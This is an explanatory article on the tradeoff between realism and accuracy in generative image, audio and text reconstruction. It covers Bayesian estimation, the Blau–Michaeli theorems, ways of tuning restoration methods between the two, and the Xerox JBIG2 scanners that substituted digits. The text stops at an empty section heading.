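# The tradeoff between realistic output and faithful output in generative reconstruction

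## What reconstruction is and what can go wrong

Reconstruction means estimating an original image, sound or text from a degraded, compressed or partial version of it. A phone does this when it sharpens a distant face, and a hospital scanner does it when it computes a picture from fewer measurements than the picture has pixels. The input doesn't fully determine the original, so the system fills in the rest using patterns from its training data. Older methods tended to leave blur, blocks or hiss where information was missing. Generative systems, which learn to produce data resembling real photographs, recordings or text, add clean detail that can be wrong. Theorems published since 2018 show that some of this error is unavoidable, because near the limit of what any system can achieve, more realistic output is less accurate on average.

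### Why one input can have several originals

A number plate filmed from far away shows the difficulty. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) filmed traffic on a Brazilian road for *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* and kept five distant and five close images of each plate. Their systems received the distant images at 16 by 48 pixels, which leaves less than seven pixels of width for each of the plate's seven characters. At that size R, K and H can blur into nearly the same shape, so even someone who can predict how each letter will blur can't tell from the image which one was on the plate.

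Let x be the original and y the input. Then y = A(x) + n, where A is the blur, masking or compression and n is noise. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, use this equation to describe erased pixels, JPEG compression and accelerated magnetic resonance imaging. If A discards information, or if the noise swamps it, several originals fit the same y and no computation on y alone can tell them apart. A degradation is invertible when only one x could have produced y. Perfect recovery is then possible, as Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Looks Too Good To Be True*.

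The same thing happens with sound. Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, replaced one speech sound in a word with a burst of noise, leaving "fa#tr", which fits both "faster" and "factor". Their listeners, patients with electrodes implanted to locate seizures, heard one complete word or the other. The same recording could produce either word on different trials, so the difference came from the listener. With words played singly, they tended to hear whichever of the two they had heard earlier in the session (75.8% of trials on average). When the real speech sound was present, it largely determined which word they heard.

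### Distortion and realism

Researchers judge a reconstruction by two separate criteria. The first is distortion, the average difference between the output and the original under a chosen measure. It is written E[Δ(X, X̂)], where X is the original, X̂ is the output, Δ is the measure and E is the average over all cases. The most common measure is mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels in the two images. Computing distortion requires the original.

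Realism is how hard it is to tell a system's outputs, taken as a whole, from genuine data. It can be judged without comparing an output to its original. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, call it perceptual quality and measure it as a distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distributions of genuine images and outputs. A distribution gives the probability of every possible image. The definition is based on a guessing game in which an observer sees one image, equally likely to be genuine or an output, and must say which it is. The best possible success rate is ½ + ½·d_TV(p_X, p_X̂), where d_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical, so that the observer does no better than chance, and 1 when they don't overlap.

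A system can score perfectly on realism and terribly on faithfulness. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, point out that a decoder can reach optimal realism without receiving a single bit, by picking good pictures at random from a fixed database. Asked to restore a blurred plate, it would return a sharp photograph of something else. The opposite failure is a grey overlay of R, K and H, which is never very far from the right letter but which no one would mistake for a real one.

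The phrase "taken as a whole" matters in the definition because a set of outputs can be unrealistic even when each image looks realistic. If a system turned every ambiguous smear into a crisp R, no single image would look suspicious, but a thousand of them would contain too many Rs. Realism also depends on the data used for comparison. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given distribution, so a tiny scan of a handwritten digit is realistic among such scans but not among photographs.

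### Prior, posterior and three ways to answer

The prior, p(x), is the probability a system assigns to each possible original before it receives the input. License plates have strong priors. The older Brazilian layout has three letters and then four digits, so a smeared first character may be a B but cannot be an 8. French plates leave out I, O and U because drivers and cameras confuse them with other characters. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) builds this rule into its plate reader, which changes an O in a letter position to a D.

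The posterior, p(x|y), gives the probability of each possible original x given the input y. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior, p(x), times p(y|x), the probability of getting this input if x were the original. The input affects the posterior only through p(y|x).

As an invented example, suppose the letters R, K and H are equally likely to produce a given smear. The smear then favours none of them, so the posterior equals the prior. If R, K and H occur in that position in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, their posterior probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. A system can turn these probabilities into an output by three rules. The error column in the table counts any two different letters as a squared difference of 1.

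| Rule | Notation | Output for this smear | Exactly right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | E[X\|Y=y] | a grey overlay of all three letters | never | 0.31 |
| Most probable estimate | argmax p(x\|y) | R, every time | 50% | 0.50 |
| Posterior sampling | x̂ ~ p(x\|y) | R, K or H, drawn with odds of 5:3:2 | 38% | 0.62 |

The posterior mean is the probability-weighted average of the possible originals. No other rule has a lower mean squared error, but its output is usually blurry because an average of sharp images is rarely sharp.

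The most probable estimate, which always outputs the single likeliest original, avoids the blur, but K and H never appear in its output, however many plates contain them. Blau and Michaeli saw this effect in pictures made of 100 small tiles, each drawn at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. They added noise to the pictures and then removed it. The posterior mean gave smudged digits, while the most probable estimate gave more and more blank tiles as the noise increased. All the blanks are the same image, whereas every handwritten digit is slightly different, so under heavy noise the blank is more probable than any single digit image. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) gives an extreme example in which 1% of originals are blank and the rest vary continuously. The most probable estimate is then always blank and is wrong 99% of the time.

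Posterior sampling picks one possible original at random, with probabilities given by the posterior. Over many inputs, the letters appear in their true proportions, so realism is perfect. But in the example, it is wrong more often than the most probable estimate, and its wrong answers are as crisp as its right ones. This assumes the correct posterior. A real system only approximates the posterior from the data its makers collected, and a skewed prior produces equally crisp errors in different proportions.

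### How systems learn to be realistic

A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks. The generator produces outputs, and the critic learns to distinguish them from real data. Training then changes the generator so that the critic fails more often. As Theis explains, the critic's score approximates a distance between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real data, so training pushes the outputs directly towards realism. Designers of reconstruction systems add a penalty for distortion to keep the output near the original.

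A diffusion model learns from genuine images to which its makers have added noise in varying amounts, and its task is to remove the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. For reconstruction, many solvers follow Bayes' rule at each step:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The first term on the right moves the image towards what is common in the training data, and the second moves it towards agreement with the input. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces some invented detail to the first term. That term adds content, and the second term can correct only what the input constrains.

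A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next in a large body of text. The model writes by choosing a word, appending it and repeating the calculation. In transcription, translation or summarization, the probabilities also depend on the source recording or document. Where the source is unclear, the model can choose a word that fits the sentence even if the source doesn't support it.

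### Visible damage and substitution errors

Blur, static and gaps are obvious errors. A reader who sees a smear in a plate number knows not to rely on that character. A substitution error is harder to notice because it replaces one well-formed item, such as a digit, a word or a face, with another. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, compared both kinds of error in compressed photographs. Heavy JPEG compression makes small numbers blocky and hard to read, which discourages anyone from trusting them, while a neural codec at the same file size can show clean numerals that are incorrect. Hofer and Böhme class changes to symbols, such as letters, traffic lights and wedding rings, as high-impact because a tiny change in shape can alter the whole meaning.

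A substitution error is one kind of hallucination, which means plausible content in the output that the input does not support. Other definitions differ slightly. Cohen and colleagues count realistic details that do not exist in the true image, and *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on testing image restoration, refers to "visually plausible yet incorrect content". A guess that happens to be correct is a hallucination under the first definition but not under these two. The first is more useful to a reader who has only the output and cannot know which guesses were correct. Jin and colleagues also distinguish artefacts that one can spot in the output alone from details that look reasonable until someone compares them with the original.

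The nearest evidence on how often readers catch well-formed errors comes from proofreading. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages with planted mistakes. They corrected 76% of the misspellings but only 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun". When bold italics marked the place of each mistake, the score for meaning errors rose by 37 percentage points, so the main difficulty was finding the errors. These were human-made errors in ordinary prose, and the participants had been told to look for them. Someone reading a transcript for its content has no such instruction, and a wrong digit in an invoice may not conflict with anything around it. Listeners also overlooked a missing speech sound in a classic demonstration by Warren, described in *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*. A cough replaced the sound,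 and they reported an intact sentence.

A system's own confidence score could in principle provide the missing warning, but it does not always do so. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third-placed team's system read 80.17% of the plates completely right, but its average confidence was only 2.38 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

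A system can also leave a gap instead of guessing. The French plate contest that Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan entered gave two points for a correct character, deducted one for a wrong character and gave none for a blank. A guess with probability p of being right gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds one third, so their system prints a blank below that threshold. A larger penalty raises the threshold. If a wrong character lost ten points, guessing would raise the average score only when p exceeded 83%.

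### Missing evidence and overridden evidence

An error of this kind occurs either because the input lacked the necessary information or because the system overrode information that was there. Bayes' rule offers a way to tell these cases apart. Its likelihood term, p(y|x), measures how well a possible original x explains the input y, and it can be compared for the wrong output and the true original. If the two values are about the same, the input lacked the information, and even a better program could not reliably have chosen correctly from it. The remedies are then more evidence or a visible gap. If the value is far higher for the true original, the error was avoidable, because the input contained the evidence and the system's prior or some fault in its design outweighed it.

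Plate reading provides a small example of a rule overriding evidence. When Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan required every reading to match the official format during voting between their two recognisers, the score fell from 9.62 to 9.51 out of 10 because the rule filtered out correct readings of unusual plates.

Telling the two causes apart is often harder, and a high error rate is not enough to do so. Nascimento and colleagues' text recogniser read only 2.2% of the distant plates completely correctly from a single raw image, but 29.9% after an enhancement program had processed the same image. The enhancer took no new measurement of the plate, so the raw pixels, together with general knowledge of what plates look like, determined more of the text than the recogniser had first read. Combining five enhanced images raised the figure to 42.3%, but that gain came with new evidence.

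Whether an error is avoidable also depends on which stage of the process one examines. A compression program has the whole original when it discards information, but the decoder has only the compressed file. The decoder may therefore be unable to avoid a wrong digit in the picture, even though the system's designers could have prevented it by using a few more bits for the digits.

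## The proof that realism costs accuracy

At a computer vision conference in 2018, Blau and Michaeli presented a proof that a system near the limit of what is achievable can produce more realistic output only if distortion increases. The result holds for every measure of distortion and every program that works from the degraded input alone, whatever its training data or computing power.

### A smudge that is a 6 or an 8

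Suppose a scanned page contains many identical smudges, each originally a 6 with probability 0.7 or an 8 with probability 0.3. If 0 stands for a 6 and 1 stands for an 8, a number in between stands for a blend. For example, 0.3 is a 6 with a faint extra stroke.

The posterior mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Its squared error is 0.09 when the true digit is a 6 and 0.49 when it is an 8, which averages to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the lowest average squared error any output can achieve, but the output doesn't look like a real digit.

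The most probable estimate is always a 6. It is wrong whenever the true digit is an 8, so its error is 0.30, and the reconstructed page contains no 8s.

Posterior sampling prints a 6 seven times in ten and an 8 three times in ten. The smudge holds no further information about the true digit, so the draw is independent of it. The probability of printing an 8 for a true 6 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability of printing a 6 for a true 8 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The page therefore has crisp digits in the right proportions, but 42% of them are wrong.

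The real-or-fake guessing game measures the realism of each rule by the observer's best success rate, ½ + ½·d_TV, where d_TV is the total variation distance between the rule's outputs and genuine digits. For the posterior mean, d_TV is 1 and the observer is always right. For the most probable estimate, d_TV is 0.3 because 30% of genuine digits are 8s and none of the outputs are, so the observer is right 65% of the time. For posterior sampling, d_TV is 0 and the observer is right half the time.

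The system can compromise by printing an 8 with probability q, where q lies between 0 and 0.3. Its error probability is then 0.3 + 0.4q, and the total variation distance is 0.3 − q. As q rises from 0 to 0.3, the observer's success rate falls from 65% to 50% and the share of wrong digits increases from 30% to 42%. No program can improve on this tradeoff, because nothing in the smudge indicates when to print the 8.

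### The four theorems

Blau and Michaeli define the best realism available at each level of distortion as

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

The minimum is taken over every rule for turning an input into an output, including rules that use chance. The function d is a divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. One example is the total variation distance.

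Many image researchers had blamed the conflict on crude measures such as mean squared error. They hoped a better measure would automatically reward realistic output, and some compared images through a neural network's internal features instead of pixel by pixel. The first two theorems show that no measure can be relied on to reward realism automatically.

Minimizing a distortion measure can produce perfectly realistic output by coincidence. Suppose the page has a second smudge, as common as the first but with the odds reversed, so that it is an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 6 with probability 0.3. If distortion is the share of wrong digits, the most accurate rule prints a 6 for the first smudge and an 8 for the second. Half the outputs are 8s, and so are half the genuine digits, so realism is perfect with no loss of accuracy. If the first smudge instead makes up 80% of the inputs, the best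 answer to each smudge stays the same, because it depends only on the posterior for that smudge. But 38% of the genuine digits are now 8s, compared with 20% of the outputs, so realism is no longer perfect.

Theorem 1 generalizes this. If the degradation is not invertible and only one rule minimizes the average distortion, then an arbitrarily small change in the data can make that rule's outputs differ in distribution from genuine data. The outputs could match the originals in distribution under every such change only if the rule drew from the posterior. But a rule that draws at random among several outputs can be optimal only if those outputs are equally good. A rule that drops one of them would then also be optimal, which contradicts the assumption that only one rule is optimal.

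Theorem 2 deals with ties, which are common when the measure compares neural-network features, because different images can have the same features. When outputs tie, one can build two optimal rules that avoid different members of the tied set. The two rules produce different output distributions, so at least one doesn't match the distribution of genuine data. Minimizing the measure therefore can't guarantee realism.

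By Theorem 3, P(D) never rises as the allowed distortion grows, because every rule that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one. If the divergence is convex, as total variation is, the curve is convex too. This can be shown by tossing a coin for each input to choose between the best rules at two distortion levels. The average distortion then lands between the two levels. The mixture's divergence from genuine data is at most the average of the two rules' divergences, and the best rule at that distortion is at least as good as the mixture.

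Because the curve is convex, a designer who is already close to the lowest possible distortion gives up a lot of realism for a small gain in accuracy. Near perfect realism, a small gain in realism requires a large loss of accuracy.

This proof uses no property of the distortion measure, so the result holds for every such measure. But the curve can still be flat. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) gives a toy example with a noise-free source. Copying the source unchanged achieves zero squared error, zero divergence and the best possible classification together, and these goals conflict only when noise is present. Theorems 1 and 2 explain why a conflict is normal once information is missing.

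Theorem 4 shows that when distortion is mean squared error, some perfectly realistic system has an error of at most 2·D_min, where D_min is the lowest error any system can reach. Posterior sampling is such a system. Given the input, the truth and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior. Each has an average squared distance of D_min from the posterior mean, and because the draws are independent, the average squared distance between them is 2·D_min. In the smudge example, the error is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. Engineers usually quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score in decibels (dB) that rises as squared error falls. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 10·log₁₀(2), or about 3 dB.

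Perfect realism often adds less error than posterior sampling does. Blau and Michaeli also work through a number x that follows a bell curve with variance 1 and reaches the system as y = x + noise. If the noise also has variance 1, the posterior mean is y/2 and its error is 0.5, but its outputs vary too little, with a variance of only 0.5. Multiplying y by 1/√2, about 0.71, instead gives outputs that follow the same bell curve as the originals. The error rises to 2 − √2, about 0.59, which is 17% more than the posterior mean's error and far below the 1.0 of posterior sampling. With nine times as much noise variance, perfect realism raises the error by 52%.

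Later theorems extend the argument to compression with a limited number of bits, to text, and to a system's uncertainty and robustness.

### The exact curve for squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found a formula for the lowest error at each level of realism. They measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. If two distributions are piles of sand, its square is the smallest average squared distance over which one must carry the grains to turn one pile into the other. With this measure,

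D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

Here D* is the mean squared error of the posterior mean, P* is the distance between the posterior means and genuine data, and P is the largest distance the designer will accept. The images and the degradation affect the tradeoff only through D* and P*.

The derivation starts by splitting the error of any output X̂ into two parts:

E‖X − X̂‖² = D* + E‖X* − X̂‖²

where X* is the posterior mean. D* is the unavoidable part, and the rest is the price of moving away from the posterior mean. No other term appears because, given the input, the truth is as likely to pull the output one way as the other on average. To come within P of genuine data, the outputs must cover at least P* − P of the distance from the posterior means. The cheapest route is the straight one, and its cost is the square of its length.

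In the smudge example, the posterior mean is always 0.3. Moving 70% of these estimates to 0 and 30% to 1 gives an average squared distance of 0.21, so P* = √0.21, or about 0.46. The formula then gives D(0) = 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42, the error of posterior sampling. On the page with two equally common smudges, the posterior means are 0.3 and 0.7, and moving them to 0 and 1 gives an average squared distance of only 0.09. Perfect realism there has an error of 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, which the system achieves by always printing the more likely digit. Posterior sampling would increase the error by another 0.12.

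Interpolation reaches every other point on the curve. Let X̂₀ be the most accurate of the perfectly realistic systems. The best output at distance P is the weighted average

X̂_P = (1 − P/P*)·X̂₀ + (P/P*)·X*

For the single smudge, the halfway point averages each sampled digit with 0.3, which gives 0.15 or 0.65.

| Rule | Output | Mean squared error | Wasserstein-2 distance | Best observer's success | Right digit |
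|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 100% | never |
| Halfway average | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 100% | never |
| Posterior sampling | 0 or 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 50% | 58% |
| Most probable estimate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 65% | 70% |

The halfway average closes half of the realism gap and adds a quarter of the extra error that closing the whole gap would add. The extra error grows with the square of the fraction closed, so the first tenth of the gap adds 1% of the total and the last tenth adds 19%. A designer can therefore get somewhat sharper pictures with little extra error.

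The table also shows that the realism ranking depends on how realism is measured. By Wasserstein-2 distance, the posterior mean is both more accurate and more realistic than the most probable estimate. But the best observer can always tell that the posterior mean, a blend of digits, is not genuine, and often mistakes the most probable estimate, a crisp 6, for genuine data. The halfway average is closer to genuine data than the posterior mean is, but it still doesn't look like a real digit.

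Freirich and colleagues also found that posterior sampling is the most accurate way to get perfect realism only when the input determines some components of the image exactly and contains no information about the others, as with the single smudge. They consider this unlikely in most practical cases, so a system that samples from the posterior usually gives up more accuracy than realism requires.

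### Early experiments on digits and photographs

Blau and Michaeli tested the theory on the noisy pages of handwritten digits described earlier. They used a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, whose critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between outputs and genuine images. They trained the generator to minimize mean squared error plus λ times that estimate, producing a separate denoiser for each of several values of λ from 0 to 0.3. As λ rose, the digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. One denoiser had the same squared error as the most probable estimate but far more realistic output, so the most probable estimate was not on the frontier.

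They also compared 16 super-resolution programs, which enlarge small pictures, at fourfold enlargement on a standard set of photographs called BSD100. They measured realism with NIQE, a score that checks an image against the statistics of natural photographs without using the original. They measured distortion in six ways, including one based on neural-network features. In every plot, the corner for low distortion and high realism was empty. Near that corner, programs with better realism had worse distortion, while further away the two often improved together. The most realistic programs had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the mean squared error.

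An empty corner in a plot of 16 programs doesn't prove that no program can reach it, since the gap might only reflect the methods of the time. NIQE is also only a stand-in for the divergence in the theorem. But the experiment did show that ranking programs by distortion alone could mislead. People had rated SRGAN, which uses a critic in training, as excellent, but it did not score well on any of the six distortion measures.

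Freirich and colleagues tested interpolation on the same photographs with 12 programs. Averages of the outputs of EDSR, an accurate network, and ESRGAN, which produces realistic images, came closer to the estimated optimal curve than the other programs did. A mixture of 12% EDSR and 88% ESRGAN had nearly the same root-mean-square error as one version of SRGAN (18.15 against 18.09), but the mixture's image patches were statistically closer to real photographs. The researchers estimated the curve using EDSR's output as the posterior mean, so a more accurate network would shift it.

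### Methods that move along the curve

Averaging two networks requires a suitable pair for every kind of damage. Since 2024, researchers have looked for more direct ways to reach a chosen balance between realism and accuracy.

In *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) aim for the end of the curve where realism is perfect and error is as low as that allows. They train one network to predict the posterior mean and a second to learn the direction of the straight line from each prediction to the real image. To restore a picture, the system starts at the predicted mean and follows these directions in small steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is perfectly realistic and its squared error is no larger than that of posterior sampling. The system also adds a little noise to the starting point. Some randomness may be necessary because, in the single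 smudge example, no fixed rule could turn the same 0.3 into both a 6 and an 8.

Other methods use one diffusion model with an adjustable setting. A diffusion sampler normally adds fresh noise at each step as it cleans up an image. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, multiply that noise by a factor between 0 and 1. At 0 the process ends at the posterior mean, and at 1 it samples from the posterior. They prove that the values in between give optimal tradeoffs when the posterior is a bell curve. In a test with a mixture of two bell curves, the error roughly doubled as the factor rose from 0 to 1. On blurred and noisy photographs of faces, low settings gave faithful but soft images, while the highest gave natural-looking faces whose fine details differed from the originals.

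In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the most probable estimate, which takes much less computation than the posterior mean. They add noise to it and run posterior sampling from there, and the amount of noise sets the position on the curve. Their proof that the starting point is nearly as accurate as the posterior mean assumes that the posterior has a single sharp peak. They argue that this assumption suits ordinary restoration, where one image usually dominates, and report that the method also works when the assumption fails. It fails for the smudge, whose posterior has one peak at 6 and another at 8, and the most probable estimate is 0 while the posterior mean is 0.3. Substitution errors arise on inputs like this, which could be either of two symbols, so the proof gives little assurance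 of accuracy for them.

Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, train a network that can jump between noise levels in one step. The network averages its direction of travel over a stretch of the path from noise to image, and a setting called the lookahead determines how long that stretch is. With the shortest lookahead, the network returns the posterior mean, and with the longest, its outputs follow the distribution of real images. If the data follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the settings in between trace the optimal tradeoff curve between accuracy and realism exactly.

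Experiments on real images measured the curve of realism against accuracy, using PSNR for accuracy and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for realism. FID compares the neural-network features of outputs and genuine images as groups, and is lower for more realistic output. When 90% of the pixels in animal portraits were missing, moving from the shortest to the longest lookahead improved FID from 13.49 to 9.11 and lowered PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB. For portraits with motion blur, FID improved from 20.37 to 14.04 and PSNR fell from 25.40 to 23.31 dB. Both losses are below 3 dB, but this is only a rough check on the theorem because neither end of the range is an exact optimum. In a separate test that removed noise from human faces, the range of possible compromises was narrow for light noise and wide for heavy noise, as the theory predicts. Control over the tradeoff was imperfect when the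 missing pixels formed a solid box, because the curve became irregular near the longest lookahead.

Some published plots of this tradeoff don't measure realism. *Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compares methods for fourfold enlargement by plotting PSNR against LPIPS. One of its settings beats CTMSR, which was trained to do well on LPIPS, on both scores. But LPIPS uses neural-network features to compare each output with its own original, so Ohayon and colleagues list it as a measure of distortion. PSNR and LPIPS therefore both measure kinds of accuracy, and they can improve together without contradicting the theorem.

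The methods also differ in what they count as perfect realism. Blau and Michaeli compare the distribution of all outputs with that of all genuine data. Wang and colleagues use a stricter, conditional definition that compares the possible outputs for one input with the posterior for that input. Only posterior sampling meets this definition, so the squared error always doubles. In the bell-curve example, multiplying y by 0.71 meets the overall definition with an error of 0.59, but it fails the conditional one because it gives only one output for each reading. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) warns that results for the conditional tradeoff do not carry over directly to the overall one, or to compression.

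Five posterior samples of the smudge would include both digits 83% of the time, which would show a user that the digit is uncertain. A system that always returns the same crisp digit for that smudge would hide the uncertainty, even if its outputs were perfectly realistic overall.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a system has to give up accuracy for realism only at the frontier. Ohayon and colleagues compared their method with ten others on 3,000 face photographs degraded by blur, shrinking, noise and JPEG compression. Their method had the best scores for both realism (FID, 37.46) and accuracy (PSNR, 26.37 dB). GFPGAN, an older method, scored 46.72 and 24.99 dB, so the newer method improved on it in both respects. If a rival beats a system on both measures, the theorem can't explain that system's errors. An engineer who attributes a wrong digit to the tradeoff therefore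 first has to show that the system was close to the frontier.

Distortion and realism are also averages, so they don't show where errors are concentrated. Suppose that one digit in ten on a page is the 6-or-8 smudge and the rest are legible. Posterior sampling then gets only 4.2% of all digits wrong, but it gets 42% of the smudges wrong.

The theorem also allows a system to avoid guessing. A system could copy the legible digits and print a question mark for each smudge. Genuine pages contain no such marks, so the total variation distance for single digits is 0.1, and the best observer's success rate at telling output from genuine digits rises from 50% to 55%. But the system never presents a guess as a fact. The mathematics shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring realism, and the designer decides whether the task justifies that loss.

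A low distortion score does not guarantee the right meaning, either. In a black-and-white scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, changing five pixels from white to black could turn a 6 into an 8. The altered page would still have a PSNR of about 53 dB, far higher than the 26.37 dB of the best face restoration above. Shifting the brightness of every pixel by 1% of the full range would change no digit, but the PSNR would be much worse, at 40 dB.

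A designer could measure distortion by counting wrong symbols instead of pixel differences. This would penalize errors that change the meaning, but the theorem would still apply because it holds for any distortion measure. However, Blau and Michaeli found that the tradeoff tends to be milder for measures that capture similarity of content.

### When the wrong detail is an identity

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added classification error to the tradeoff. In their model, each original belongs to one of two classes, such as two digits or two people, and a classifier assigns the restored image to one of them. They define C(D, P) as the lowest possible rate of wrong labels when distortion is at most D and the distance from genuine data is at most P.

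For a fixed classifier, they prove that C(D, P) never rises when either limit is relaxed, and that it is convex if the divergence is convex. The argument is the same as for the two-way tradeoff. Relaxing a limit leaves more rules to choose from, and one can mix two rules by tossing a coin. Demanding more realism therefore either raises the lowest achievable rate of label errors or leaves it unchanged. In the smudge example, a reader who takes the printed digit at face value is wrong 30% of the time if the system always prints a 6, and 42% of the time if the system has to be perfectly realistic.

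Liu and colleagues also consider the best possible classifier, designed using knowledge of how the restoration works. Given sampled digits, it would output 6 every time, bringing the error back to 30%. They prove that no restoration can reduce the lowest achievable classification error below that of the degraded input, so this classifier could do no better. When a degraded image could have come from either class, the evidence for one cancels some of the evidence for the other, and later processing can't separate them. The degradation doesn't raise the lowest achievable error if it never makes members of different classes look alike, as when blur removes the grain of the paper without making a 6 resemble an 8.

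An enhanced face therefore contains no more evidence of identity than the blurred photograph it came from. Enhancement still helped the text recogniser in the license-plate experiment because that recogniser did not make the best possible use of the raw pixels. When the type of damage is known, Liu and colleagues recommend training the classifier on similarly damaged images and skipping restoration. When it is unknown, they suggest keeping a classifier trained on clean images and making a low error rate for that classifier one of the goals of the restoration.

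A person who compares a restored face with a passport photograph is in a similar position to the fixed classifier, because they are used to clean images and tend to believe what they show. A test by Ohayon and colleagues suggests how far a convincing face can be from the right one. They measured the angle between a face-recognition network's descriptions of the output and the original, where a larger angle means a weaker match. DifFace, a diffusion method, had the second-best FID of the 11 methods and the best Precision, another measure of realism. It also had the largest identity angle, 45.8 degrees, compared with 30.7 for the method with the best FID.

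## Xerox scanners that replaced digits

A system can produce clean but wrong digits without being trained to make its output realistic. In July 2013, a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine, and the copy showed wrong floor areas in three places, all in legible type. The German researcher David Kriesel published the images in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* and followed the case there until Xerox released a fix.

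### The plan, the cost table and the test sheets

Each room on the plan had a box giving its area in square metres. In the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as only 14, which revealed the error. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. Three of the four digits differ, so the machine had probably swapped a patch larger than a single character. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while the 7556 produced different wrong numbers in each of three runs. Text recognition was switched off, so the errors were in the image itself.

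A cost table that the 7535 had scanned several weeks earlier showed 85 where the paper original had 65. The error was noticed because such tables normally list figures in ascending order. After Kriesel published the two versions side by side, readers found a second error that he had missed, a 60 that had become an 80.

He then printed sheets of numbers in 7-point Arial, scanned them on the 7535 and compared the results with the originals. Many 6s had become 8s, while the 6s around them were correct. The false 8s had the small dent on the left that an 8 has and a 6 lacks, so the machine had pasted in pieces of real 8s. In his later tests, scanning a single page was enough to produce false figures. These sheets prove the fault existed, but because small type triggers it, they don't show how often it affected ordinary letters.

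Xerox (2013) eventually listed 14 groups of affected models in its WorkCentre, WorkCentre Pro, BookMark and ColorQube lines. It said the fault affected scanning to digital files but not printing, copying or traditional fax. Kriesel cites reseller data that put the number of machines in the hundreds of thousands.

### How pattern matching saves space

The affected files used JBIG2, a format for black-and-white images that the International Telecommunication Union first approved in February 2000. A printed page repeats the same few dozen shapes many times, and JBIG2 lets a program store each shape once. Ye and Cosman (2003), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Text Image Compression With JBIG2*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

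1. The encoder, the program that writes the file, cuts the page into connected groups of black pixels. Each group is a symbol and usually corresponds to one character.
2. It compares the symbols with one another, for example by counting the percentage of pixels that differ.
3. If that percentage is below a threshold, it treats the symbols as the same and stores one representative in a dictionary.
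4. For each symbol on the page, it records a position and a dictionary number. The decoder, the program that opens the file, pastes the numbered picture at that position.

A JBIG2 file of a page with 200 copies of the letter e can store one picture of an e and 200 short references to it. *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard*, a paper written while the format was in draft, promised compression up to eight times that of existing standards "with imperceptible loss of quality".

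The weak point is the threshold for treating two symbols as the same. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point Arial is about 14 pixels tall and 9 wide, or 126 pixels. If five pixels separate a 6 from an 8, the two differ by 4%. An encoder that accepts differences of up to 10% would store them as one symbol, even though a person could read both.

The format doesn't prevent this. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2019), the current text of the standard, specifies exactly how a decoder must rebuild the page but lets the encoder decide when two symbols are "essentially the same". It names "substitution errors" as the hazard of the method. The hazard wasn't confined to Xerox. Apryse's *JBIG2 Compression Issue*, a support exchange about another company's software, describes a document in which the Cyrillic letter н became и.

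### Storing the differences

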